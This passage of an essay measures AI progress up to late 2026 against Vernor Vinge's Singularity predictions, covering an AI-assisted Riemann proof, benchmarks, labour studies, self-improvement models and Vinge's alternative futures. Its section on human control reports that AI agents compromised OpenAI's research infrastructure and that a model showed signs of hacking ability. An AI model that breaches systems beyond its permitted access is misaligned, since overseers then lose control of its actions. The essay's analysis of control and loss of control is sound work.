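The next day the volunteers who maintain Lean's main mathematics library certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. The library already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, rather than a slightly different one that would not settle the hypothesis. Several separately written programs then checked the logic. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument, so long as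 ordinary set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran their own checks and found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

### What the proofs say about the machines

The machines worked much more independently on some of these results than on others. The journalist Konstantin Kakaes wrote that most of OpenAI's results of 6 October came from a single prompt, while Alpöge had guided Claude through months of repeated attempts (summarised in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). But Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

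The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence of AI's general mathematical strength, because people had singled out the problem in advance. In earlier results, AI may have been solving famous problems that happened to suit it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in a comment reprinted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Few people expected a proof so soon. Skilled forecasters had put the chance of AI solving another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026 at 10%, according to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

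In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede don't accept that the machines have proved anything. They define a proof as something that people can share and that gives them insight, a definition that 17 million lines of Lean don't meet. This is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want, but the hypothesis is still true and a computer has checked the argument for it. Their definition does point to a separate skill, explaining an idea to other people, and Moshkovitz's struggle with the Unique Games paper suggests that the models were still bad at it. The models also worked on questions that people had posed, so these results don't show whether a machine can choose a fruitful question.

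The number theorist Kevin Buzzard remarked, in a line McBurnett also quotes, that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Within two days Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, though it left thirteen steps unproved. A shorter version of the Lean proof followed on 25 November. People were having trouble with the proof's length and poor presentation, but they were making progress, unlike Vinge's flatworm, which could never understand opera. Nothing here requires strong superhumanity, and the weak kind, which is a matter of speed, describes the machines' mathematics more closely.

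### Forecasting

By late 2026, AI systems were about as good as people at predicting events, but not clearly better. No AI had won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, until that September, when AI systems took the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. Scores are based on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. In 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question, which means they gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability on average. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found a gap of 0.26 points, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026.

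A team's combined forecast usually beats those of most of its members, so a tie with ten professionals may mean that the machines are already better than most individual forecasters. But the machines also competed as a team, so the result can't show whether any one of them would beat the best human.

### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closest to testing whether machines can do most paid work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, including product designs, animations, architectural plans, games and edited videos. Half had taken more than about 11 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces finished work. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's. An agent's score is the share of projects it passes.

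The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, or 6 of 240 projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, or about 99 projects, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

That is a very fast rise, and by late 2026 machines could often equal a paid designer or animator. They still failed most of the projects, however, so even this fairly low threshold for superhuman intelligence remained out of reach. The index also leaves out jobs that need a physical presence or a lot of discussion with the client. A pass means the work was about as good as one professional's, whereas Vinge's definition requires a machine to surpass people. Much of the work in the index is creative, so it is some of the best evidence available on the creative half of that definition.

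METR's time horizons cover mostly software work and put the machines much further ahead. To measure one, METR has skilled people do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

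In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR's November 2026 report gives horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, measured on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

In METR's data from early 2025, the longest tasks a model could do 80% of the time were about a fifth as long as its time horizon. If that ratio still held, the 27 hours would shrink to between five and six. The people who set the times were also competent professionals, not the best in the world, and they lacked the knowledge an employee builds up over years in a job. METR found the models improving on hard-to-score work too, but they showed poor judgment on such work when METR asked them to design new tests. A machine with these weaknesses could be extremely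 useful to a software company and still fall short of Vinge's definition.

### Easy questions

An AI that surpasses humans in every intellectual dimension must also be able to do what most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tests this with 544 questions that people find simple. Kelly and colleagues built them from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

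The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question.

The gap between the two scores indicates that the models did not always fail the same questions. A model that always failed the same 3% of questions, and only those, would score 97% by either method. For the consistent score to drop to 86%, it must get at least another 11% of the questions right on some attempts and wrong on others. The models could answer nearly all the questions, but not reliably. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure a model's best performance without showing its worst.

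People make careless mistakes too, and Vinge's definition only requires a machine to do better than they do. On text, the best models may already be close to that. Pictures are a more serious problem. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text, so this weakness may not disappear as models get better at reasoning.

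### A bachelor's bathroom

In his 2012 talk on first movers, Vinge said he had always figured that a robot able to clean a bachelor's "unprepped" bathroom would come very close to satisfying the Singularity, and that he still "sort of" thought so. This test depends heavily on vision, because the robot would have to recognise unfamiliar objects in odd positions and under bad light. It would also have to decide what to scrub, throw away or leave alone.

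By "unprepped" he meant that nobody had put sensors or markers in the room to help the robot. By 2012 this requirement seemed less important to him. He said that people also rely on surroundings that suit them, after hundreds of millions of years of evolving alongside other living things. He loved watching videos of robots but wanted their makers to disclose the filming conditions.

Robots had already passed the easier version. In the early 2020s the American company Somatic began renting out a robot that cleans toilets in offices and other large buildings. The company first maps each room, and a person demonstrates the cleaning in a simulation. Private homes are harder. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in houses that were not in its training data. It put dishes in the sink and wiped up spills, but made many mistakes. That October 1X began taking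 orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried it, a person controlled it remotely throughout, and it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

Household robots would have had to improve enormously in a year to pass Vinge's test by late 2026. He was wrong to expect such a robot only when the Singularity was close if he also assumed that equally hard intellectual problems would remain unsolved until the robot arrived, because the Riemann hypothesis was resolved first. Moravec would have been less surprised, since he had pointed out in the 1980s that computers find adult reasoning easier than the perception and movement of a one-year-old. A robot's clumsy hands don't count against the forecast, but its difficulty recognising what is on the bathroom floor does. Kelly and colleagues found the same kind of weakness in models that have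 no body.

### Machines before amplified people

Vinge expected amplifying human minds to be the easier route, and in 2012 he still saw a good chance that the first greater-than-human intelligence would be "humans plus the Internet". He called the world's seven billion people an "installed base" of machines that could already pass the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for human in conversation. Instead, most of OpenAI's October results needed a person only to write the prompt. Alpöge's work with Claude looks like the partnership Vinge had in mind, but the machine led at the end. Vinge was right that all those people on the internet would be valuable, but he didn't foresee that developers would train language models on their writing.

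### Whether it has already happened

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is the best-known person to suggest that the Singularity is under way. In June 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole past which nothing can return, and the singularity lies further in. Taken literally, Altman's sentence means that the singularity has become unavoidable, but not necessarily that it has happened. In his next sentence he says that humanity is "close to building" digital superintelligence. In February 2026 he told a summit in India that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

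His post went further, claiming that "in some big sense" ChatGPT was already more powerful than any human who had ever lived, because hundreds of millions of people relied on it every day. Reliance on that scale shows influence, which a popular search engine also has, whereas Vinge was talking about how well a single mind can think.

Altman expected people living through the change to find it manageable and each wonder to soon become routine. Moravec had expected the same for anyone who took part in the transition. Vinge thought people who did not take part would be unable to follow events, but as of December 2026 most people could still follow them.

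Aaronson (2026) came nearer to saying that the old predictions had come true. In September 2026, before the Unique Games and Riemann proofs, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* recalled that twenty years earlier, sceptical computer scientists had said they would worry about AI when it broke out of containment or solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Both had now happened, and Aaronson had lost patience with people who responded by naming something else AI had yet to achieve.

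Vinge had made a similar complaint in 2012, saying that when an inventor finally does what the experts called impossible, they look at it and reply, "Yeah, but that's cheating." This is a serious challenge to anyone who denies that the threshold has been crossed. But the sceptics Aaronson describes had named those feats as warnings of what was coming, so their appearance is a reason to expect superhuman intelligence soon. And judging the systems of 2026 by Vinge's own definition does not change the standard after the fact, because he fixed it in 2007, long before anyone knew which abilities machines would acquire first.

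Yudkowsky did not say that superhuman AI had arrived either. He compared the Riemann proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, well below the 90% needed for weapons. He thought the methods behind the proof should work for anything a computer can test definitively, including much of the work of improving AI.

Williams, who writes about AI, treats that as only one possibility. The other is that skill at such problems doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The evidence from late 2026 lies between the two. Outside mathematics, models were improving quickly at freelance work and had caught up with professional forecasters, but they still failed at most of the freelance projects, at some simple pictures and at the design of useful tests. As long as they do, no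 public model surpasses humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, and the event has not happened by Vinge's own definition.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no single level of ability will suddenly transform the economy or make AI dangerous. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine that can do most of what people can do. They wrote that businesses and governments would learn nothing about what to do next from a company's announcement that it had built AGI, because the effects depend on how people use the technology, and putting it to use takes decades.

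As of late 2026, machines had passed the best humans at proving theorems before they could match an ordinary freelancer at most jobs, so a single date for crossing Vinge's threshold would hide how uneven their abilities are. But Vinge thought the threshold mattered because a mind better than any human's could do the research that produces the next one, not because of its effect on business. A machine may not need to be good at everything to do that research.

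## What was to follow: lost jobs, runaway progress and the end of the human era

Before superhuman intelligence arrived, Vinge expected people to see machines take over increasingly high-level jobs, until the old predictions of technological unemployment came true. They would also see ideas spread faster. The event that set off the runaway progress would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it. He imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they were "just tweaking some parameters". After that, he expected progress to race beyond anyone's control and the human era to end.

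### Automation of higher-level jobs

In 1993, Vinge thought the change in jobs had already begun. Programs for algebra and engineering drawing had freed people from drudgery, and he concluded that truly productive work belonged to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". If he was right, demand for skilled workers should fall first, and unemployment should eventually rise across the whole economy.

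Economists have found signs of falling demand for young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used monthly ADP payroll records for millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how exposed they were to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do. Between late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed occupations in the same firm. Older workers in the most exposed occupations kept their jobs. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI rather than use it for help.

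Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025) found a similar pattern in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, using the career histories of 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to bring generative AI into its work. Within six quarters, junior employment at adopters fell by about 8% relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer people.

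Studies of workers in general have found almost no effect from AI. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time.

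Martha Gimbel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, measured how quickly Americans were moving between occupations:

D = ½ × the sum over all occupations of |share of workers now − share at the start|

D is the fraction of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, it rose only about one percentage point more than over the same length of time during the internet's early spread. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic (2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but weak evidence that young people were getting fewer jobs in those occupations.

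These results are more consistent than they seem. If young people in exposed occupations make up 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their employment lowers total employment by about a quarter of a percent, which a study of all workers would easily miss. Layoff figures also don't capture firms that stop hiring graduates.

Economists disagree more about the cause. American interest rates rose steeply from March 2022, and technology firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic cut back, so young programmers would have struggled even without AI. Comparing jobs inside one firm controls for any shock that affects the whole firm equally, but not for a decision to save money by cutting junior technical staff first.

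None of these studies covers the models of autumn 2026. AI agents became far better at freelance work in the year after October 2025, so the economists were measuring the effects of much weaker systems. US unemployment stayed below 5% up to the end of 2025. There was some evidence that AI was reducing the number of people in skilled jobs while experienced workers kept theirs, which fits Vinge's remark about a smaller elite. There was no evidence of the mass unemployment he expected later.

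### Faster ideas and surprised researchers

Vinge said his ideas had once taken decades to reach the wider culture but now took about eighteen months. He admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age. Nobody has a good way to measure how fast ideas spread, because they rarely have a clear starting date and people disagree about when one has become commonplace. Product use is easier to measure, but the 100 million people who had reportedly tried ChatGPT after two months had not necessarily absorbed any new idea. Vinge's own idea spread slowly. He first put the Singularity in print in 1983, and Sam Altman used the word in the title of an essay about his company's plans 42 years later.

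Forecasts made in advance give better evidence of whether AI progress has been surprising. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several tests. The best model at the time scored about 7% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and the forecasters expected about 13% by the middle of 2022. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the actual figure was 50%.

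AI specialists predicted AI progress somewhat better than general forecasters, but still not well. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the specialists put the chance at 8.6% on average and the general forecasters at 2.3%. Two companies' models reached that standard in July 2025.

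Part of the surprise comes from the way people test models, as Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) explain in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* If a question has a ten-digit answer, one wrong digit spoils it, just as one mistake can spoil a long task. As the chance of getting each digit right rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of whole answers that are correct rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Researchers who counted only whole answers would think later models had suddenly gained an ability that earlier ones lacked, even though accuracy on single digits had improved steadily.

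People close to the research were still underestimating how much AI was speeding it up in 2026. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team did not expect to find much acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% that year. But the companies have also met targets they set in advance. In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met this goal with a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

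Researchers have often been surprised by how fast their models improved, but much less by the direction. Vinge's joke about parameters was apt, since training a language model consists of adjusting them. No one knows yet whether an adjustment that produced superhuman intelligence would come as a surprise.

### How AI could speed up its own development

The runaway that Vinge expected from superhuman minds could also begin with AI that is only good at AI research:

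1. AI systems write code, run experiments and suggest better training methods.
2. The better methods get more useful work out of the same chips.
3. The improved systems do more research in the same time, and find further improvements.

Diminishing returns work against this, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Economists and AI forecasters often compare the two effects using a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software efficiency here means how much useful AI work a given amount of computing produces.

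Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same. Each doubling of software efficiency then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The AI also does research twice as fast after each doubling, so:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 1.4, each doubling requires 64% more research than the last, but the AI works 100% faster, so the doubling takes only 82% as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 10, 8 and 7. If r is 0.8, each doubling requires 138% more research, which outweighs the gain in speed, so the next three doublings take about 14, 17 and 20 months.

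| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 months | 24 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.4 | 10 months | 5 months | 5 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite period, about five and a half years in this example. Real software would reach some limit first, and r would fall as the software approached it.

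The values 0.8 and 1.4 are close to the estimates in Epoch AI's *Do the returns to software R&D point towards a singularity?* (2024), which put r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. The method compares efficiency gains with research effort, which is hard to measure, especially in fields where many people work on the same problem without publishing.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated 1.2 for AI research as a whole, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling took a year, the second would take almost three years at the bottom of that range and about seven months at the top. They thought full automation of AI research would probably fit more than three years of progress into one year, and gave about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years into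 one.

### Experiments and the shortage of chips

The simple model assumes that research consists entirely of thinking, and more AI systems can do more of that. But AI researchers learn mostly from experiments, and each experiment uses chips. A common way to allow for this is to write research input as:

R = L^a × C^(1−a)

L is the amount of thinking that people and AI systems do, C is the computing power available for experiments, and a is a number between 0 and 1. If C stays fixed while better software increases L, the feedback has an effective strength of a × r. When a is one half, an r of 1.4 gives an effective strength of 0.7, and progress slows instead of accelerating, with each doubling taking about 35% longer than the last.

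The outcome could be worse still if thinking cannot replace experiments at all. Once there were enough researchers to keep every chip busy, adding more would only lengthen the queue. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to try to measure how easily research labour and chips can replace each other. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two. A value well above 1 means that a company short of chips can largely make up for it with more research labour, and a value near zero means that it can't.

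They got 2.6 when they counted a company's total computing power, and about zero when they counted how many experiments on the scale of its largest models the company could run, allowing for the growth in the size of these experiments. If researchers can learn most of what they need from small models, the first figure is more relevant and a runaway is possible. If some improvements only show up in large models, the supply of chips will limit progress. The data came from too few companies to decide between the two.

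OpenAI calls computing power a limiting factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. Companies keep buying chips, so computing power is not fixed, but it can grow only as fast as people build factories, data centres and power stations.

### What the companies reported in 2026

Google DeepMind found little sign of runaway progress. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, concluded that AI was automating some parts of AI research but not significantly accelerating it end to end. Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

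AI was nevertheless writing most of the code. The share of code changes in which AI did about three quarters of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of changes. According to FutureSearch (2026), which publishes forecasts about AI, Google judged that the model had reached neither of its warning levels for automating and accelerating AI research. FutureSearch estimated a chance of about 31% that Google would report crossing one by the end of 2027.

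Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, seemed to take a different view in an interview published on 29 November. He said a major factor in the lab's recent gains was self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to design, train and debug its successors. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks to 18 November.

The two statements could both be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a lab may need increasing help from AI to keep improving at its usual rate. AI could then be a major factor in progress even if the overall pace hasn't changed. Frequent releases are also weak evidence of faster progress, since a company can divide the same gains among more models. The October report deserves more weight because it compared progress with an earlier trend, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the size of the effect.

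Faster coding speeds up research only modestly when researchers spend much of their time on something else. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The job then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so the researcher works 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has used similar reasoning to argue that a big rise in Anthropic's code output may have produced a much smaller gain in research. Some of his colleagues disagree.

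METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence on the other side. The public basis for its estimate that progress had doubled in speed is an index that combines many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

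METR suggested two reasons why including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less specialised in passing tests than its competitors' are. Anthropic's view was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, but that its central estimate in the private version was only just below a doubling.

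OpenAI's figures show that its AI agents do a large amount of work, but of very uneven quality. Before June 2026, the agents worked fewer hours than its research staff. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that in November the agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. Kinniment and colleagues had found public models similarly uneven.

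Together, these reports suggest that AI has sped up research substantially at one company, probably somewhat at another, and not measurably at a third. They provide little evidence about r, because a lab that hands half of its work to machines gets a one-time speedup whatever r is. To show that r is above 1, researchers would need to see a second doubling arrive sooner than the first, with almost no human work involved and without a faster supply of chips. No lab met these conditions in December 2026.

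### A hundred hours, two months or several years

Vinge's "month or two" starts when superhuman intelligence arrives, so nobody can test it yet. But the pace of progress toward it can be compared with the pace he imagined. AI developers would have to work six times as fast to fit a year of progress at the old rate into two months, twelve times as fast to fit it into one month, and about 88 times as fast to fit it into the 100 hours of his hard takeoff. METR thought Anthropic's speed-up could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

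The years up to 2026 look more like a soft takeoff. Altman thought it had already begun in 2025, but most people who followed the subject did not agree. Vinge expected this kind of argument.

Progress toward superhuman intelligence could start slowly and still be fast at the end. In the simple model with r at 1.4, the first doubling takes a year but the fifteenth takes less than a month. But training a large new AI model has so far taken months, so a transition lasting 100 hours would have to come from something quicker, such as brief extra training or better software around an existing model.

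Such a finish would still differ from the hard takeoff Vinge feared, which would have no obvious precursors. Vinge (2005) suggested that a hard takeoff might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as an accidental marketing success, or as the climax of an arms race. An arms race could still start one, but it would be unlikely to come without warning, because by 2026 the leading companies were publishing reports on how close they were to self-improving AI.

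### How far human control still holds

The human era would end, in Vinge's sense, once other minds drove events. In 1993 he even imagined that people who chose to stay as they were might keep "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". People could therefore lose control and still approve every decision, if machines determined the options and nobody could judge those options. To show that the human era continues, one would have to show that people can stop or redirect the machines and understand enough to know when they should.

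People clearly could stop AI agents in 2026. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down its training service and, for two weeks, paused the trial-and-error training of its latest models for release. People also set the company's research priorities, chose which results to pursue and decided what to release. High-level planning made up very little of its agents' output.

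But the agents had got into the infrastructure before anyone stopped them, and restricting one model did not slow the work much. In August OpenAI limited its Astra model to more secure systems after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power used for this type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of what was freed. Vinge had argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, and that competition would favour the more dangerous versions. He might not have expected OpenAI to accept the restriction to its own disadvantage.

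Understanding is the weaker part of human control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A company that learns months later that it may have crossed its own threshold has less control than its written rules suggest.

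The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, it judged that existing systems lacked the abilities this would require, but models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI wrote in September that it did not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

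In 2005 Vinge hoped that intelligence amplification would let researchers keep up as events neared runaway progress. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. Those interventions show that the agents still needed people, and gave people regular chances to see what the agents were doing. As the agents need less help, researchers will have to check their work deliberately. They already cannot read all of it, because there are more than three agent-workdays for every human workday.

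## Futures of war, collapse and a long human era

All of this assumes that civilisation survives and that AI keeps improving, and Vinge took neither for granted. He thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but he told an audience in September 2005 that it was "not at all a sure thing", and he worked out in some detail what might happen instead.

### Why he drew up several futures

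In *Possible Futures for Software*, the abstract of his April talk to computing specialists, Vinge (2005) admitted that no one knew what software would be like in twenty years. He therefore picked a few factors that would probably shape it, including hardware, the management of large projects and the demand for "secure computing", and built a scenario for each of several combinations.

Vinge modeled his approach on the scenario planning that oil companies used. Before the 1973 crisis, planners at Shell had described a sharp rise in oil prices, and former Shell staff later helped found a consultancy that Vinge mentioned on his slides. A planner lists the early signs of each future, watches for them, and may be able to prevent a bad one. Vinge conceded that no set of scenarios covers every surprise. In 2012 he advised choosing scenarios at the extremes of what you can bring yourself to believe.

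Vinge warned in a Lightspeed interview that year, *Vernor Vinge*, that people keep using some mathematical models after learning that they don't work, because the definite answers are so attractive. The warning applies to his own use of the hardware trend.

Vinge ranked the dangers but gave no probabilities, so nobody can score the scenarios as a forecast. He told Reason in 2007 that the most likely thing to prevent the Singularity was a physical disaster, above all nuclear war between states. He thought it less likely that people would fail to work out the software, and less likely still that they had badly underestimated the brain's computing power.

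### A world without chips

Three of the four scenarios in the April 2005 talk follow from what happens to exponential growth in hardware. If it continues, it leads to the Singularity, and if it levels off, to the stalled future of "Legacy Software Forever". If it collapses, the result is "The Machines Stop", a name that echoes E. M. Forster's 1909 story about people who depend on a failing machine.

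Vinge doubted that a software failure could stop everything, as long as people used many different programs. He worried more about semiconductors, because almost everything contains them and many of the parts are identical. An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion was the obvious threat, but he thought the dependence was dangerous in principle. He also thought people happily ignore a catastrophic risk that nobody can quantify when the habit that creates it brings ever greater rewards.

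Vinge proposed two modest remedies. He wanted people to discuss the known threats without assuming they were minor, and he wanted to encourage hobbyists who build things without semiconductors. He wrote that these hobbyists might save civilisation, though they wouldn't save many lives.

An accident in July 2024 supports his view of software. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, but computers running other operating systems kept working. Having different operating systems may offer less protection if a few AI models write most new software and repeat the same mistakes in all of it.

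Chip production has become an even clearer single point of failure than it was in 2005. By the mid-2020s, one company in Taiwan was making about 90% of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only one Dutch company could supply. Losing either company would be a disaster for AI developers, but existing chips would still work. Vinge's scenario requires something that disables chips nearly everywhere at once, and nobody has identified a likely cause.

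### A world of perfect policing

The fourth scenario, "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", doesn't depend on hardware improving at a particular rate. Vinge presented it in 1996 and barely explained it on his 2005 slides. Boing Boing (2006) quotes a fuller account by the journalist Wendy Grossman, who heard him speak at a conference on computers and privacy. Police forces, tax collectors, security agencies and copyright owners all have reasons to want control over other people's computers, so they don't need to conspire.

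Vinge imagined that manufacturers would reserve a small part of every chip, and some of its bandwidth, for regulators. He called this the Secure Hardware Environment. Older machines would disappear as they became obsolete, so nobody would have to confiscate them.

Internet users had found ways around most earlier attempts to restrict encryption and content, as the programmer John Walker recalled in Fourmilab's *Digital Imprimatur*, an essay that Vinge cited. Putting the controls into hardware would make them harder to escape, because users can replace a program but can't easily remove part of a chip.

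The science-fiction writer Charles Stross argued in *The Panopticon Singularity*, which he drafted in 2002, that perfect law enforcement would be oppressive because legislators pass laws expecting most offenders to escape. They often only want to send a message, and they leave obsolete laws in force because ignoring them is easier than repealing them. If machines caught every offence, almost everyone would be found guilty of something. Stross estimated that 30% of British people had smoked cannabis, which then carried a possible prison sentence.

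Vinge thought the scenario needed "spectacular (and malignant)" improvements in software. Language models have since provided much of what was missing. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of 16 million, and still couldn't listen to everyone. A person speaks roughly 16,000 words a day, or about 8 million word fragments a year. At the 2025 price of a cheap language model, about ten cents per million fragments, having the model read everything one person says would cost around 80 cents a year. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost more, but a government no longer needs large numbers of people to listen to it.

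No country was reserving part of every chip for regulators. The closest proposal was a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 that would require advanced AI chips to report their location so that officials could enforce export controls.

Vinge told Reason that governments could hardly block the Singularity by such means but might pervert it. He also saw hope in a modern economy's need for millions of happy, creative people, which requires a government to give them at least the illusion of freedom. He thought the illusion might have to become very like the real thing. This argument weakens if machines do the creative work, because the government then has less need to keep people happy.

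### Three paths after a failed Singularity

In a 2007 talk in San Francisco, Vinge began with the Age of Failed Dreams, a scenario in which the software never works, and then considered what might happen to humanity over tens of thousands of years.

Vinge illustrated the possibilities with diagrams that plot the level of technology against human population instead of time. A line traces the path humanity has taken, so the viewer sees the whole human era at once. Vinge measured technology by the power of the largest single source people could use, according to a summary of his talk by its host, Stewart Brand. The line starts with fewer than 100,000 people and 0.3 kilowatts, roughly what a human body can produce, passes a billion people and one-megawatt steam engines, and reaches 13-gigawatt power stations.

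Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. Vinge pointed out that even the Black Death barely shows in the line. If it killed a fifth of the world's people, the drop was a tenth of an order of magnitude, or 2% of the width of a diagram running from 100,000 people to ten billion. The scale makes humanity look steadier than it felt to people at the time. A war that killed half of all people would move the line by only 6% of the width.

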